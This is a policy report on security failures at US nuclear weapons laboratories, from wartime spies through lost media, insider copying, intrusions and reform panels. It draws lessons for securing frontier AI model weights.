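Congress has mostly tightened the cap. In the late 1990s it limited how much the government would reimburse contractors for senior executives' pay, and it extended the limit to all employees for defence and space contracts awarded from the end of 2011. Two years later it passed a lower cap for every agency. Raising the cap for all contractors would benefit large defence contractors as well as AI researchers, and many members of both parties would probably oppose it.

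An exemption for one laboratory would be easier to pass. A government-run frontier AI laboratory would need Congress to appropriate billions of dollars for computers, and the same bill could exempt the laboratory's researchers from the pay cap and require DOE to decide on pay requests within a fixed number of days. Members willing to fund the computers might not object to another $900 million for the researchers, though the salaries would be easier to attack in an election campaign than the computers.

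## What security failures have the laboratories had?

Soviet spies at Los Alamos passed on the design of the first plutonium bomb before anyone had tested it. Since then the laboratories have lost track of disks, keys and documents several times, and three protesters walked up to the main uranium store at the Y-12 plant, another contractor-run site. Investigators have proved few thefts by foreign states, but in several cases they never found out what had happened.

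### Four spies at wartime Los Alamos

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist who fled to Britain in 1933. He became a British citizen and received clearance to work on the British atomic project from 1941, according to the UK Government's *What's the Context?* (2020). He came to the United States with a group of British scientists in 1943 and moved to Los Alamos the next year. There he worked on implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium with explosives until it detonates, and gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the bomb. His spying probably sped up the Soviet bomb by a year or two, according to Physics Today's *Klaus Fuchs*.

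No one at Los Alamos caught Klaus Fuchs spying. American codebreakers identified him from wartime Soviet cables in 1949, when he was leading the physics department at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre. He confessed, and on 1 March 1950 a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison, of which he served nine.

Theodore Hall was 18 when Los Alamos recruited him from Harvard. In late 1944 he contacted Soviet officials while on leave in New York and gave them an account of implosion, which helped them check what Fuchs had told them. The same cables exposed Hall, but he admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him in 1951. The government did not want to reveal in court that it had read Soviet codes, so it never charged him.

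Until 1995 the public knew of only two Soviet spies at Los Alamos, according to Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*. One was David Greenglass, an Army machinist who passed sketches to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, and later went to prison. The historians Klehr and Haynes identified a fourth spy, Oscar Seborer. An informant told the FBI about him in 1955, but Seborer had already moved to the Soviet Union, and he died in Moscow in 2015. The laboratory's historian now lists him with the other three (Carr (2020), in *The Story of Oscar Seborer, Atomic Spy*).

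These cases are weak evidence about private employers, because Fuchs belonged to the visiting British mission, Greenglass and Seborer were soldiers, and the Army drafted Hall while he was at Los Alamos. They are still the most damaging thefts in the laboratories' history. Fuchs and Hall acted mainly from political conviction, which checks on debts and arrests would not have picked up.

### Suspected Chinese espionage

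Later investigations focused on China. The Congressional Research Service (2000) covers several, including those code-named Tiger Trap and Royal Tourist. In Tiger Trap, the FBI suspected an engineer at Livermore of passing neutron bomb secrets to China. He left the laboratory in 1981, and prosecutors never charged him.

The Royal Tourist investigation led to the conviction of Peter Lee, a physicist. He admitted that on a trip to China in 1985, while he worked at Los Alamos, he had told Chinese scientists classified details of how lasers can simulate conditions inside a nuclear explosion. He pleaded guilty in 1997 and spent a year in a halfway house instead of prison.

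In 1995 American analysts concluded that China had obtained classified information about the W88, a submarine-launched warhead designed at Los Alamos. DOE convened a panel of weapons designers, which agreed that there had been a limited compromise. The investigation that followed, Kindred Spirit, led to the laboratories' best-known security case, but it never established who had given China the information.

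### Wen Ho Lee

After its inquiry, DOE told the FBI that "the most logical suspects" were Wen Ho Lee, who wrote weapons simulation codes in Los Alamos's X Division, and his wife Sylvia, who had also worked at the laboratory. A later Department of Justice review found that DOE had seriously misrepresented the evidence, suggesting that the panel's findings were broader than they were. As a result, the FBI ignored many other possible sources of the leak. The review still concluded that Lee had warranted investigation.

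The FBI had looked into Lee twice before, in 1982–84 and 1994–95. The third investigation began in 1996, and for much of the time it was the lowest priority in the foreign intelligence work of the FBI's Albuquerque office. Justice Department lawyers turned down a surveillance request that, according to the review, they should have accepted. FBI agents could have searched Lee's computer files without a surveillance order, but they received poor legal advice and did not try.

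Meanwhile Lee kept his access to secrets, which the FBI at first wanted so that he would not realise he was under investigation. In August 1997 the FBI's director told DOE to disregard the investigation when deciding what Lee could see, but DOE did not act until December 1998. For most of the investigation he could enter a vault holding 50,000 classified documents and use the division's classified computers. He copied more weapons codes onto a tape in 1997.

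Lee had moved files from the classified computer system to an unclassified one and then copied them onto portable tapes. The FBI discovered this only after he agreed to a search of his office in March 1999. Los Alamos dismissed him that month. In December a grand jury indicted him on 59 counts, 39 of which carried a possible life sentence. The judge denied him bail after prosecutors described him as a grave danger to the country, and he was held in solitary confinement.

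After receiving fuller information, Judge James Parker ordered Lee's release in August 2000, but the government appealed and Lee stayed in jail. On 13 September Lee pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully keeping national defence information, and prosecutors dropped the other 58, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000). His sentence was the 278 days he had already served.

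Parker said that the executive branch had "led [him] astray" and apologised to Lee for the conditions in which it had held him. He also told Lee that his crime was serious and that 278 days was not an unjust punishment. Federal guidelines would have suggested 37 to 41 months.

Prosecutors never charged Lee with spying, and he denied giving anything to China. He said he had thrown away seven missing tapes, but FBI agents dug through the Los Alamos landfill and did not find them. The Justice Department review rejected accusations of racial bias, although a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos said Lee's Chinese ancestry had played a large part in making him a suspect. In 2006 the government and five news organisations paid Lee more than $1.6 million to settle his lawsuit over leaks to the press.

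For an AI company, the tapes are more relevant than the espionage allegation. Lee had legitimate access to a large, valuable body of code, and the laboratory did not notice for about five years that he had copied it onto portable tapes. A researcher who copied model weights would be doing much the same thing.

### The hard drives behind the photocopier

On 7 May 2000, as a wildfire approached Los Alamos, staff found that two hard drives were missing from a vault in X Division. The drives belonged to the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, which responds to threats involving stolen or improvised nuclear weapons. Each was about the size of a deck of cards and held information that could help a hostile country or group develop a weapon.

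Laboratory rules required staff to report the loss within eight hours, but the director heard of it only on 1 June. Some employees argued that the drives did not count as missing until colleagues had checked whether another laboratory had borrowed them for an exercise. Managers rejected this explanation. On 16 June the drives turned up behind a photocopier, inside the division's secure area but outside the vault.

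Howard Baker, a former Republican senator, and Lee Hamilton, a former Democratic congressman, reviewed the incident for the energy secretary. In *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (2000), they could not say whether someone had left the drives there all along or returned them during the search. They also could not rule out that the drives had been missing since January. Nobody knows whether anyone copied them, and prosecutors brought no charges.

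Officials told the reviewers that the documents on the drives were correctly classified as Secret. Baker and Hamilton thought so much information in one small object was more dangerous than any single document, and wanted DOE to classify such collections accordingly. The same reasoning applies to model weights.

After the Lee case and then the search for the drives, employees feared prosecution for mistakes. Baker and Hamilton called the damage to morale and productivity the most worrying known consequence of the incident, and recommended ending "zero tolerance" so that people would report errors.

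### The disks that never existed

Los Alamos continued to have trouble keeping track of its disks. In December 2003 it could not account for ten, according to the Los Angeles Times' *10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work*, though officials thought staff might have destroyed them without recording it. The following March, staff found that someone had destroyed another disk without the proper paperwork.

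On 7 July 2004 Los Alamos employees reported two more classified disks missing. A week later a laser partly blinded a student. Laboratory officials said that in both cases staff had ignored procedures and then tried to hide what had happened. On 16 July the director, Peter Nanos, suspended all but the most critical work at the laboratory. DOE then ordered its other sites to stop using their most sensitive classified disks and drives until they had counted them, which cost those sites about $13 million.

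The disks had never existed. Staff had entered bar codes for disks they expected to make but never made. They later falsified the inventory to cover up the error, according to GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005).

Most office work resumed within a month, but the last activities did not restart fully until 27 May 2005. During the shutdown, staff identified more than 3,400 safety and security concerns. They also destroyed about 15,000 pieces of classified removable media and moved the remaining 20,000 into 20 central vaults. The shutdown delayed work on several warheads, but almost all the programmes had caught up by the end of September 2005.

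Los Alamos estimated that the shutdown cost $121 million, excluding most support costs. NNSA's figure of $370 million was an upper limit, so the true cost was probably between the two. The University of California, which operated the laboratory at the time, paid little of it. NNSA cut the university's fee for the year to $2.9 million out of a possible $8.7 million, which NNSA (2005) called the largest reduction it had ever imposed on a national laboratory. NNSA also proposed to reject $14.3 million of the shutdown's costs and reimbursed the rest.

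DOE had already decided in 2003 to open the Los Alamos contract to competition, after a series of management problems. These included allegations that employees had bought goods for themselves with government money, which the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Operations at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2003) examined. The security incidents added to the pressure, and a new operator took over in June 2006.

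### Classified files in a mobile home

Four months later, on 17 October 2006, local police answered a call at a mobile home in Los Alamos and then searched it for evidence of drug dealing. They found a flash drive containing classified documents and several hundred printed pages with classified markings. The Washington Times (2006) identified one resident as Jessica Quintana, who had worked for a laboratory subcontractor. The police had arrested her male housemate on drug charges.

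Quintana had scanned paper documents into a searchable archive for weapons designers, working in one of the laboratory's 139 vault-type rooms. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory* found that none of the ports on the classified computers in the room had been blocked. After the Lee case, the energy secretary had ordered the laboratories to make it physically impossible to move classified files onto unclassified devices. Seven years later, many of Los Alamos's roughly 2,700 classified work areas still had open ports.

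Quintana could also print classified documents, although her work did not require it. Her colleagues said they could not hear the printer above the noise in the room. The inspector general considered her deliberate disregard of the rules the main cause, but the laboratory had made it easy for her to break them.

*From One Lab to Another*, an article by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, cites an insider's briefing for a count of 408 classified documents on at least three drives. The inspector general did not publish a count. Quintana had taken the material home to catch up on her work, according to her lawyer. She pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received probation. Investigators have reported no evidence that anyone passed the files to a foreign government.

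DOE proposed fining the University of California, which had run the laboratory for most of the scanning project, $3 million. According to POGO, the university refused to pay. POGO also described two other cases in which Los Alamos employees emailed classified documents from insecure laptops or networks.

### Livermore's keys and guards

Livermore has had fewer well-known incidents, but two raised doubts about its guard force. In the spring of 2003 guards lost a set of master keys, and an electronic master key card also went missing. DOE's inspector general pointed out later that year that the guards had been slow to report the losses. Changing the locks cost well over $1 million. No one is known to have used the keys to get in.

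In April 2008 DOE staged a mock attack on the Livermore laboratory. The attackers reached the building where the laboratory kept its plutonium and obtained simulated nuclear material. A rapid-fire gun mounted on a guard vehicle reportedly failed to work. DOE gave Livermore its lowest rating for the performance of its guards and for its protection of classified material. The laboratory then retrained the guards and repaired equipment.

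NNSA had already planned to remove Livermore's largest stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, partly because protecting them near so many houses was expensive. It finished removing them in 2012. Failing a mock attack is embarrassing, but it lets a laboratory find a weakness before a real intruder does.

### The break-in at Y-12

Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists broke into Y-12. Oak Ridge Today (2012) named them as Megan Rice, Michael Walli and Greg Boertje-Obed. Rice was an 82-year-old nun. They cut through three fences and reached the building that holds most of the country's stock of highly enriched uranium. They painted slogans on it, hit the wall with a hammer, and sang until a guard arrived, about 20 minutes later according to POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*.

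Y-12 was spending about $150 million on security that year and had a reputation as one of the safest sites in the country. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) found a series of failures:

- A fixed camera covering the area had been out of order for about six months.
- One guard used a movable camera that showed the intruders cutting through, but he did not see them on the screen.
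- Another guard silenced an alarm without looking outside.
- Guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance work.
- The first guard to arrive took a phone call in his vehicle and did not notice the intruders until they walked up to surrender.

One company ran the plant and its security equipment, while another supplied the guards. Federal officials knew that equipment was awaiting repair, but they told the inspector general that NNSA's contractor assurance system did not allow them to intervene while the operator had temporary measures in place. Their favourable quarterly reports relied on the operator's self-assessments.

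NNSA suspended nuclear work at the site and gave the operator 30 days to explain why it should not lose the contract. It also put the guards under the operator's control. One guard lost his job, and the guard company replaced at least three managers. Weeks later, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, a federal inspector saw a copy of the next day's written test for guards in a guard company official's vehicle, and officials had to rewrite the test.

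A jury convicted the three activists of sabotage and damaging government property. An appeals court threw out the sabotage convictions in 2015, and they went free after about two years in prison. The activists never got inside the building. The incident shows that terrorists could have reached the wall, but not that they could have taken the uranium, because a better-armed group would still have faced more fortifications and guards.

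### Former staff and foreign recruiters

Foreign governments can also approach scientists who have left. Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a physicist who worked at Los Alamos until 1988, offered to help Venezuela build a nuclear bomb. The man he dealt with was an undercover FBI agent, and Venezuela's government was not involved. Mascheroni pleaded guilty to passing on Restricted Data and received a five-year sentence in 2015. His wife, a former technical writer at the laboratory, received a year.

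In 2014 a court sentenced Jianyu Huang, a former Sandia scientist, to a year and a day in prison for taking an unclassified laboratory laptop to China and lying about it.

China has also recruited former laboratory scientists openly. In a September 2022 report based on public records, Strider Technologies, a private intelligence company, counted at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and then returned to China between 1987 and 2021. Fifteen had been permanent staff, and 13 of these had joined Chinese government talent programmes, which offer researchers money and posts. At least one had held a Q clearance. Strider said some of the 162 had gone on to work on military technology, such as hypersonic missiles and submarines.

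Los Alamos had invited most of the 162 as postdocs or visitors to do unclassified research. Going home to a job at a Chinese university is not a crime, and Strider did not show that any of them had taken classified documents. China clearly benefited from their training, but American science also benefited from their work at Los Alamos. Strider sells advice on this kind of risk, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger.

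In 2019, before Strider published its report, DOE barred its employees and contractors from joining the talent programmes of China and several other countries. In 2020 Turab Lookman, a Los Alamos scientist, received five years' probation and a $75,000 fine for lying about his application to a Chinese programme.

An AI company would face the same problem with researchers who return home, without the Restricted Data rules that bind weapons designers for life.

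### Network intrusions

Hackers have broken into NNSA's unclassified systems several times. In June 2006 officials told Congress that a hacker had taken a file with the names and social security numbers of 1,502 people from an NNSA centre in Albuquerque. The energy secretary had learned of the theft only that week, according to testimony recounted in the Department of Energy Inspector General's *Special Inquiry Report Relating to the Department of Energy's Response* (2006).

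In December 2020 DOE found that it had installed a compromised software update from SolarWinds on its networks, including NNSA's. Russian intelligence had inserted malicious code into the update. DOE said the malware had reached only business networks.

The latest known intrusion came in July 2025, when hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint, a document-sharing program. Microsoft linked some of the attacks to Chinese state hackers. DOE said the attacks began to affect the department, including NNSA, on 18 July. It said they reached only a very small number of systems, partly because most of the department used Microsoft's cloud service, which did not have the flaws. The press reported no sign that the hackers had obtained classified information. That October, the trade press reported that foreign hackers had used the same flaws to enter the Kansas City plant, which Honeywell runs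 and which makes most of the nonnuclear parts of US warheads. Reports differed on whether the hackers were Chinese or Russian.

DOE's inspector general reviews the department's unclassified networks every year and regularly finds weak access controls and old software with known flaws. The published reports omit site names, so outsiders cannot compare the weapons laboratories with other sites. The laboratories have also had recent physical security problems, such as the drone incursions at Los Alamos in fiscal 2025.

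Separating classified networks from the internet seems to have worked, as far as the government has disclosed. This is the most encouraging part of the record for protecting model weights. But a commercial AI company serves its models to customers over the internet, so it could not copy this protection without keeping some models off the market.

### The cases by type

The laboratories' own checks exposed few of the serious breaches. Codebreakers identified Fuchs and Hall, a wildfire prompted staff to look for the hard drives, and a drug investigation uncovered Quintana's files. Other losses may therefore remain undiscovered. The table uses "proven" for cases that rest on a confession, a conviction or an official finding.

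| Type | Case | What was exposed or at risk | Proven loss to a foreign state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spy | Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass and Seborer, Los Alamos, 1940s | Plutonium bomb design and related work | Yes, to the Soviet Union |
| Spy | Peter Lee, Los Alamos, 1985 | Laser simulation of nuclear explosions | Yes, to China |
| Spy, never identified | W88 information, discovered 1995 | Warhead design information | Yes, to China, but the source is unknown |
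| Would-be spy | Mascheroni, formerly Los Alamos, arrested 2010 | Weapons information | No, the buyer was an FBI agent |
| Insider who copied files | Wen Ho Lee, Los Alamos, 1990s | Weapons simulation codes | No, but seven tapes are missing |
| Careless insider | Quintana, Los Alamos, 2006 | Hundreds of classified pages and a flash drive | No |
| Lost media | Two hard drives, Los Alamos, 2000 | Information on nuclear devices | No, but nobody knows where the drives had been |
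| Lost media | Two disks, Los Alamos, 2004 | Nothing, as the disks did not exist | No |
| Lost keys | Livermore, 2003 | Access to buildings | No |
| Physical intrusion (exercise) | Livermore, 2008 | Simulated nuclear material | No |
| Physical intrusion | Y-12, 2012 | Outer wall of the uranium store | No |
| Network intrusion | NNSA's Albuquerque centre, disclosed 2006 | Personal data of 1,502 people | No |
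| Network intrusion | SolarWinds, 2020 | Business networks | Russian access, but no proven loss of secrets |
| Network intrusion | SharePoint, 2025 | A small number of unclassified systems | No |

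## Why did security failures recur, and did reforms help?

Panels have reviewed the laboratories' security and management for decades without settling why the failures continue. Richard Mies, a retired admiral, co-chaired the panel that Congress set up after the 2012 break-in at Y-12. He said at a hearing, published as the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *DOE for the 21st Century* (2016), that about 50 earlier studies of DOE and NNSA had very similar findings. The earlier panels probably misjudged the causes to some extent, and officials probably did not fully act on their advice.

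### Scientists who dislike rules

In March 1999, days after Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee, President Clinton asked his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, to examine security at the weapons laboratories. Warren Rudman, a former Republican senator, led the four-member panel, which interviewed more than 100 witnesses in about three months and called its report *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*.

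The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999) found a "deeply rooted culture of low regard" for security. Research depends on sharing information widely, and weapons physicists work on problems that few administrators understand. The panel thought this inclined scientists to resist rules written by people who did not know the work. It also found that foreign visitors on temporary assignments had sometimes supervised employees with clearances.

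The evidence for this explanation comes mostly from officials who spoke to the panel, and they disagreed on how to define the culture. The explanation fits some cases well, such as the Los Alamos staff who argued that two missing hard drives did not yet count as missing. It does not fit others, because Quintana was an archive worker, and guards lost the keys at Livermore and ignored the alarm at Y-12. The panel found the same disregard for security at DOE headquarters, where few people were academics.

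### Too many supervisors

Rudman's panel blamed DOE's organisation at least as much. Senior officials usually said "It depends" when the panel asked whom they reported to. Until a reorganisation in 1999, Sandia answered to nine DOE security offices.

DOE had nine secretaries in 22 years, so officials who disliked a reform could wait for its sponsor to leave. A task force proposed security reforms in 1990, but they came to almost nothing after the next administration took office two years later. Deputy Secretary Charles Curtis drew up more in 1996, and DOE dropped them when he left. Over roughly the same decade, DOE cut security spending by about a third, while annual foreign visitors to key weapons laboratories rose from 3,800 to 5,900.

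Confusion over who was in charge clearly made some failures worse. Lee kept his access to secrets for more than a year after the FBI told DOE that it did not have to leave him in place. At Y-12, one company maintained the cameras while another employed the guards. But Sandia, with its nine security offices, had fewer well-known failures than Los Alamos.

A commission led by John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary, reached a similar view of DOE's organisation in 2002. It described a "complicated, layered structure" that lacked accountability, according to Government Executive's *Dysfunctional management at Energy undermines missions, says report* (2002). It also found that scientists and security officials disagreed about what to protect and how.

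The two panels disagreed about control of security funds. Rudman's panel complained that managers could divert them to other work. Hamre's commission thought a separate security budget was a mistake and wanted laboratory directors to control the money and take full responsibility for security. This would make it harder for a director to treat security as someone else's job, but it would also let a director short of research money spend less on security. DOE said it had begun to carry out 39 of the commission's 45 recommendations, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), but DOE has not always finished the reforms it began.

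### Operators with little to lose

A 1998 government assessment quoted by Rudman's panel found that DOE had no adequate way to reward or punish a contractor for its day-to-day security, short of ending the contract. The University of California could earn at most $8.7 million for running Los Alamos in the year of the 2004 shutdown, and the government reimbursed almost all of its costs.

Larger fees do not necessarily solve the problem. NNSA's 2022 review of its own sites, the Enhanced Mission Delivery Initiative, warned that annual fees could create a conflict between national security and the operators' profits, according to ExchangeMonitor. An operator paid to finish a list of milestones by September has a reason to put off anything that would delay them, including a security repair. The review preferred five-year contracts with five-year extensions for good performance, which would reward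 an operator for its record over several years.

### Rules that people work round

Heavy rules can also cause failures. Staff who spend hours on pointless approvals may stop distinguishing them from the important ones. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear security agency and weapons labs at odds*, the National Academies' *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2012) cited a Los Alamos employee who needed three or four signatures to take a laptop home. Former laboratory directors complained that NNSA specified each step of the work instead of judging the results.

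The panel that Congress created after Y-12 made the same complaint in 2014. According to the National Academies, it listed "burdensome transactional oversight" among the systemic problems, meaning that officials checked individual transactions instead of whether the laboratory was doing its job. The panel's co-chairmen were Mies and Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of Lockheed Martin, which owned Sandia's operator at the time. Augustine was therefore not a neutral judge of how much supervision an operator needs, though the panel was unanimous across its 12 members.

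The best example of rules causing trouble is the two disks that were listed in the Los Alamos inventory but never existed. But few of the other cases look like attempts to escape unreasonable rules. Lee, for example, copied weapons codes onto tapes over several years, which no sensible rules would have allowed.

In *Energy Lab Commission Appeals for More Trust, Less Oversight*, the Project On Government Oversight rejected the call for lighter supervision. It accepted that red tape might hurt productivity at some laboratories but argued that others still needed strong oversight. The Y-12 break-in supports this view, because federal officials knew about broken equipment but believed their own policy barred them from intervening.

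### How many failures should anyone expect?

A workforce this large will produce some failures even if it is well run. If one in every 100,000 cleared employees decided to steal secrets each year, an organisation with 30,000 cleared staff would have three thieves in a decade on average, and about a 95 percent chance of at least one. With 3,000 cleared staff, that chance would be about 26 percent.

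The true rate is unknown, but the convictions give a rough lower bound. If the three weapons laboratories averaged 20,000 employees over the 80 years since 1946, that is 1.6 million years of work. In that period, courts convicted three people who had worked there, Peter Lee, Mascheroni and Mascheroni's wife, of disclosing secrets or trying to. That is about one for every 530,000 years of work. A Defense Department research centre counted 209 Americans involved in espionage between 1947 and 2015. If about three million people held clearances at any time, that is roughly one for every million years. The laboratories' rate is nearly twice as high, but two of the three were a married couple who acted together, and one case more or fewer would change the rate considerably.

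The number of employees is therefore a reasonable explanation for the spies, but it does not explain why the best-known losses of classified material cluster at Los Alamos. In 1998 Los Alamos had 6,900 employees, Livermore had 6,400 and Sandia had 7,500. The University of California ran both Los Alamos and Livermore, so the operator does not explain the difference either. The cause was probably local to Los Alamos, such as the way its weapons design division handled portable disks.

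### A new agency

Rudman's panel said DOE was "incapable of reforming itself" and proposed that Congress create either a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE or an entirely independent one. Congress chose the first option in an October 1999 law, and the new agency, NNSA, opened in March 2000.

Two months later the Los Alamos hard drives went missing. Rudman complained that DOE had done little to follow his panel's advice, according to Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000). The new agency was too new to blame for the missing drives, but the lost disks, the files in the mobile home and the Y-12 break-in all came later.

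The panel led by Augustine and Mies concluded that the reform had failed. DOE and NNSA had overlapping headquarters staffs, and nobody was clearly in charge of the nuclear mission. Mies said Congress had been naive to expect a reorganisation to solve cultural problems. He also thought no energy secretary would give up control of more than 40 percent of the department's budget while remaining personally responsible for certifying the weapons.

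*Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel* (Mies, 2016) made 19 main recommendations, including replacing NNSA with an office under the energy secretary's direct authority, which would have undone much of the 1999 reform. Congress did not do so, and NNSA still runs the weapons complex. The two panels wanted opposite structural changes to fix the same problem, which suggests that structure matters less than sustained attention to security from senior officials.

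The panel judged NNSA's management in general, including late and expensive construction projects. It did not show that secrets were less safe under NNSA than before.

### Polygraphs, fines and fewer disks

After the Lee case, DOE and Congress also expanded polygraph testing to thousands of laboratory employees. A polygraph records a person's breathing, sweating and blood pressure during questioning, and examiners check the charts for signs of deception. Lee had taken one in December 1998. The examiners said he had passed, but the FBI later disagreed with their reading of the charts.

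In 2002 the National Academies worked through an example of polygraph screening for 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A test set to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. If examiners set it to flag only about 40 innocent people, eight of the ten spies would pass. The example assumes a more accurate test than the panel thought likely in practice.

The threat of a polygraph test may still deter some spies or prompt confessions, but many laboratory scientists resented it. In 2006 DOE dropped routine screening for most of them and kept polygraphs mainly for cases where there was a specific reason to test someone, some intelligence work and random checks. If an AI company used polygraphs to screen thousands of staff, real thieves would be a tiny fraction of the people who failed, as at the laboratories.

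The 1999 law also let DOE fine contractors up to $100,000 for each security violation, but the rules for these fines took effect only in 2005. The Quintana case was their first major test. In addition to the $3 million it sought from the university, DOE proposed a $300,000 fine for the new operator of Los Alamos, which had been in charge for only four months when police found the files.

Recent fines are smaller and slow to come. In March 2024 the operator of the Nevada nuclear test site discovered that staff at its Special Technologies Laboratory in Santa Barbara, California, had processed classified information on unapproved computers. The Department of Energy opened a formal investigation in September 2025 (Department of Energy, 2025). NNSA proposed a fine of $196,350 in October 2026, two and a half years after the discovery (Hayden, 2026). One of the violations received the highest severity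 rating, which covers actual harm to national security or a high potential for it.

A fine of that size would matter little to a large AI company. The publicity might matter more, since customers and investors would learn that the government had found a serious lapse.

The controls on disks seem the most useful of these reforms, partly because removing a port works whether or not the scientist using the computer cares about security. In May 2004, before the shutdown over the two nonexistent disks, the energy secretary announced a plan to move classified work to computers without removable media within five years. The work was slow, and Quintana found open ports in 2006. But none of the best-known losses of classified files at the three laboratories is more recent than hers. That may be partly luck, and there may be later losses that nobody has noticed or made public.

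Department of Energy (DOE) inspectors continue to find weaknesses. The department's *Fiscal Year 2025 Year-End Report* (2025) concluded that sites generally protected nuclear material and other assets properly but did not consistently fix security weaknesses in ways that prevented recurrence. In July 2026, DOE began investigating how the operator of the Pantex warhead plant had protected a classified desktop computer, according to the department's *Notice of Intent to Investigate, PanTeXas Deterrence, LLC* (2026).

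### Replacing the operator

The government opened the contracts for both University of California laboratories to competition and awarded them to industrial consortia, which took over Los Alamos in 2006 and Livermore in 2007. The university kept a share in both consortia, with the engineering company Bechtel as a partner. Officials hoped that industrial managers would bring discipline and that larger fees would motivate them to enforce it.

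The larger fees did not prevent the next serious failure. The Los Alamos consortium could earn about $63 million in fiscal 2014, roughly seven times the university's maximum a decade earlier. The government also reimbursed the consortium for New Mexico taxes, from which the university had been exempt.

The National Academies' 2012 study found that the laboratories had strengthened safety and security enough that these no longer needed special attention, according to Lab Manager's *Strained Relations Between NNSA and National Security Laboratories Threatens Quality of Science*. Five months later the activists broke into Y-12, though it is a production plant that the study did not cover. Two years after the study, the Los Alamos waste drum burst underground.

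The waste accident cost about $500 million, according to the chairman of the 2016 hearing. Augustine said DOE's own review of the accident read much like his panel's report, describing tangled responsibilities and lapses of leadership. He had found the same problems when he investigated Y-12 for the energy secretary.

NNSA took back most of the consortium's fee for the year and later declined to extend its contract, which could have run until 2026. ExchangeMonitor's *GAO finds that Los Alamos safety culture ‘needs improvement,’ according to NNSA* (2022) reports that safety problems had also closed the laboratory's plutonium facility for years. It also reports that GAO found safety had improved somewhat under Triad, though NNSA wanted more progress.

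Losing a contract worth tens of millions of dollars a year is the heaviest sanction DOE has imposed on a laboratory operator. But most employees keep their jobs when the operator changes, and the University of California has part-owned every Los Alamos operator since 2006. DOE has never replaced a Los Alamos operator mainly for losing secrets. Purchasing scandals prompted the first competition for the contract, and safety failures ended the second operator's contract.

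The government could replace a frontier AI laboratory's operator as a sanction only if it owned the site and the models. If the developer owned its model weights and computers, the government could cancel its federal contracts or withdraw its staff's clearances, but it could not bring in another operator to run the same laboratory.

### Do federally run agencies do better?

Agencies that manage their own secrets have also had security failures, so private management may not be what caused the laboratories' failures. Rudman's panel cited the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, as a source of lessons about clear lines of authority. Prosecutors later said that Harold Martin, who worked at the NSA and other agencies, had begun taking classified material home as early as 1996.

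| Person | Employer | Secrets | How the case came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edward Snowden | Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor | NSA surveillance programmes | He gave documents to journalists in 2013 |
| Harold Martin | Booz Allen Hamilton and other contractors | About 50 terabytes of data from the NSA and other agencies | The FBI searched his home in 2016 |
| Joshua Schulte | CIA | CIA hacking tools | WikiLeaks published them in 2017 |
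| Aldrich Ames | CIA | Identities of Soviet agents working for the United States | A hunt for a mole ended in his arrest in 1994 |
| Robert Hanssen | FBI | Counterintelligence operations | The FBI obtained his file from a Russian source and arrested him in 2001 |
| Jonathan Toebbe | US Navy | Submarine reactor designs | The country he approached told the FBI |

The Snowden and Martin cases do not clearly separate the two explanations, because both men worked for private companies but the NSA ran the buildings, networks and security rules. The other four were federal employees. Two of them, Ames and Hanssen, spied for years, with far deadlier results than any known case at the weapons laboratories since the 1940s. Ames passed two polygraph tests while he was spying.

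These cases make it hard to argue that federal employment would have protected the laboratories. They do not show that federal and contractor employment are equally secure, because the agencies are larger, hold different secrets and attract different spies.

A comparison within DOE is fairer. Private contractors also run the laboratories that design reactors for Navy submarines and aircraft carriers, under a part of NNSA called Naval Reactors. Augustine called Naval Reactors enormously successful while describing the rest of NNSA as badly managed. The director of Naval Reactors serves for eight years and has a large technical staff to check the contractors' work. A commission on all 17 national laboratories reported in 2015 that those under DOE's Office of Science, which are all contractor-run, had a much better relationship with the department than the others. The Office of Science laboratories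 do little classified work, so they are evidence about management but not about keeping secrets.

Contractor management is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the failures, but it does add a risk because the government relies on operators to report their own mistakes. The example of Naval Reactors suggests that a long-serving federal director with enough technical experts can limit that risk. NNSA is short of such experts, and GAO reports that NNSA's workload is now its largest since the Cold War.

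### What the public never learns

The laboratories' poor reputation also comes partly from how widely their mistakes are published. GAO, DOE's inspector general and congressional committees all issue reports on them, and DOE announces investigations and fines by name. DOE's *Notices of Violation* includes a near amputation at Argonne National Laboratory. Some details stay secret, and officials have not said what information was involved in the Santa Barbara case or whether anyone saw it without permission.

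Private companies face much less scrutiny. Listed companies must disclose cyberattacks that would matter to investors, but companies have no general duty to tell the public when an employee copies trade secrets. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal message system. The company told its staff, but the public learned of it from *The New York Times* more than a year later. A count of known incidents would therefore make almost any AI company look safer than Los Alamos, even one that was equally careless but kept quiet.

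Differences in reporting also make it hard to judge whether the reforms worked. DOE's enforcement cases rose in fiscal 2025, which the department attributed to more significant safety and security events. But the number of violations an operator learns about also depends on how hard it looks for them and whether its staff fear punishment for reporting them.

Undetected theft is a bigger gap. Rudman's panel said the damage from espionage at the laboratories was unknown and might be "unknowable". Much of the evidence that China had obtained W88 information came from a Chinese document that an informant gave American intelligence in 1995. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent him. If so, the United States learned of one of its most serious losses partly because China chose to reveal it.

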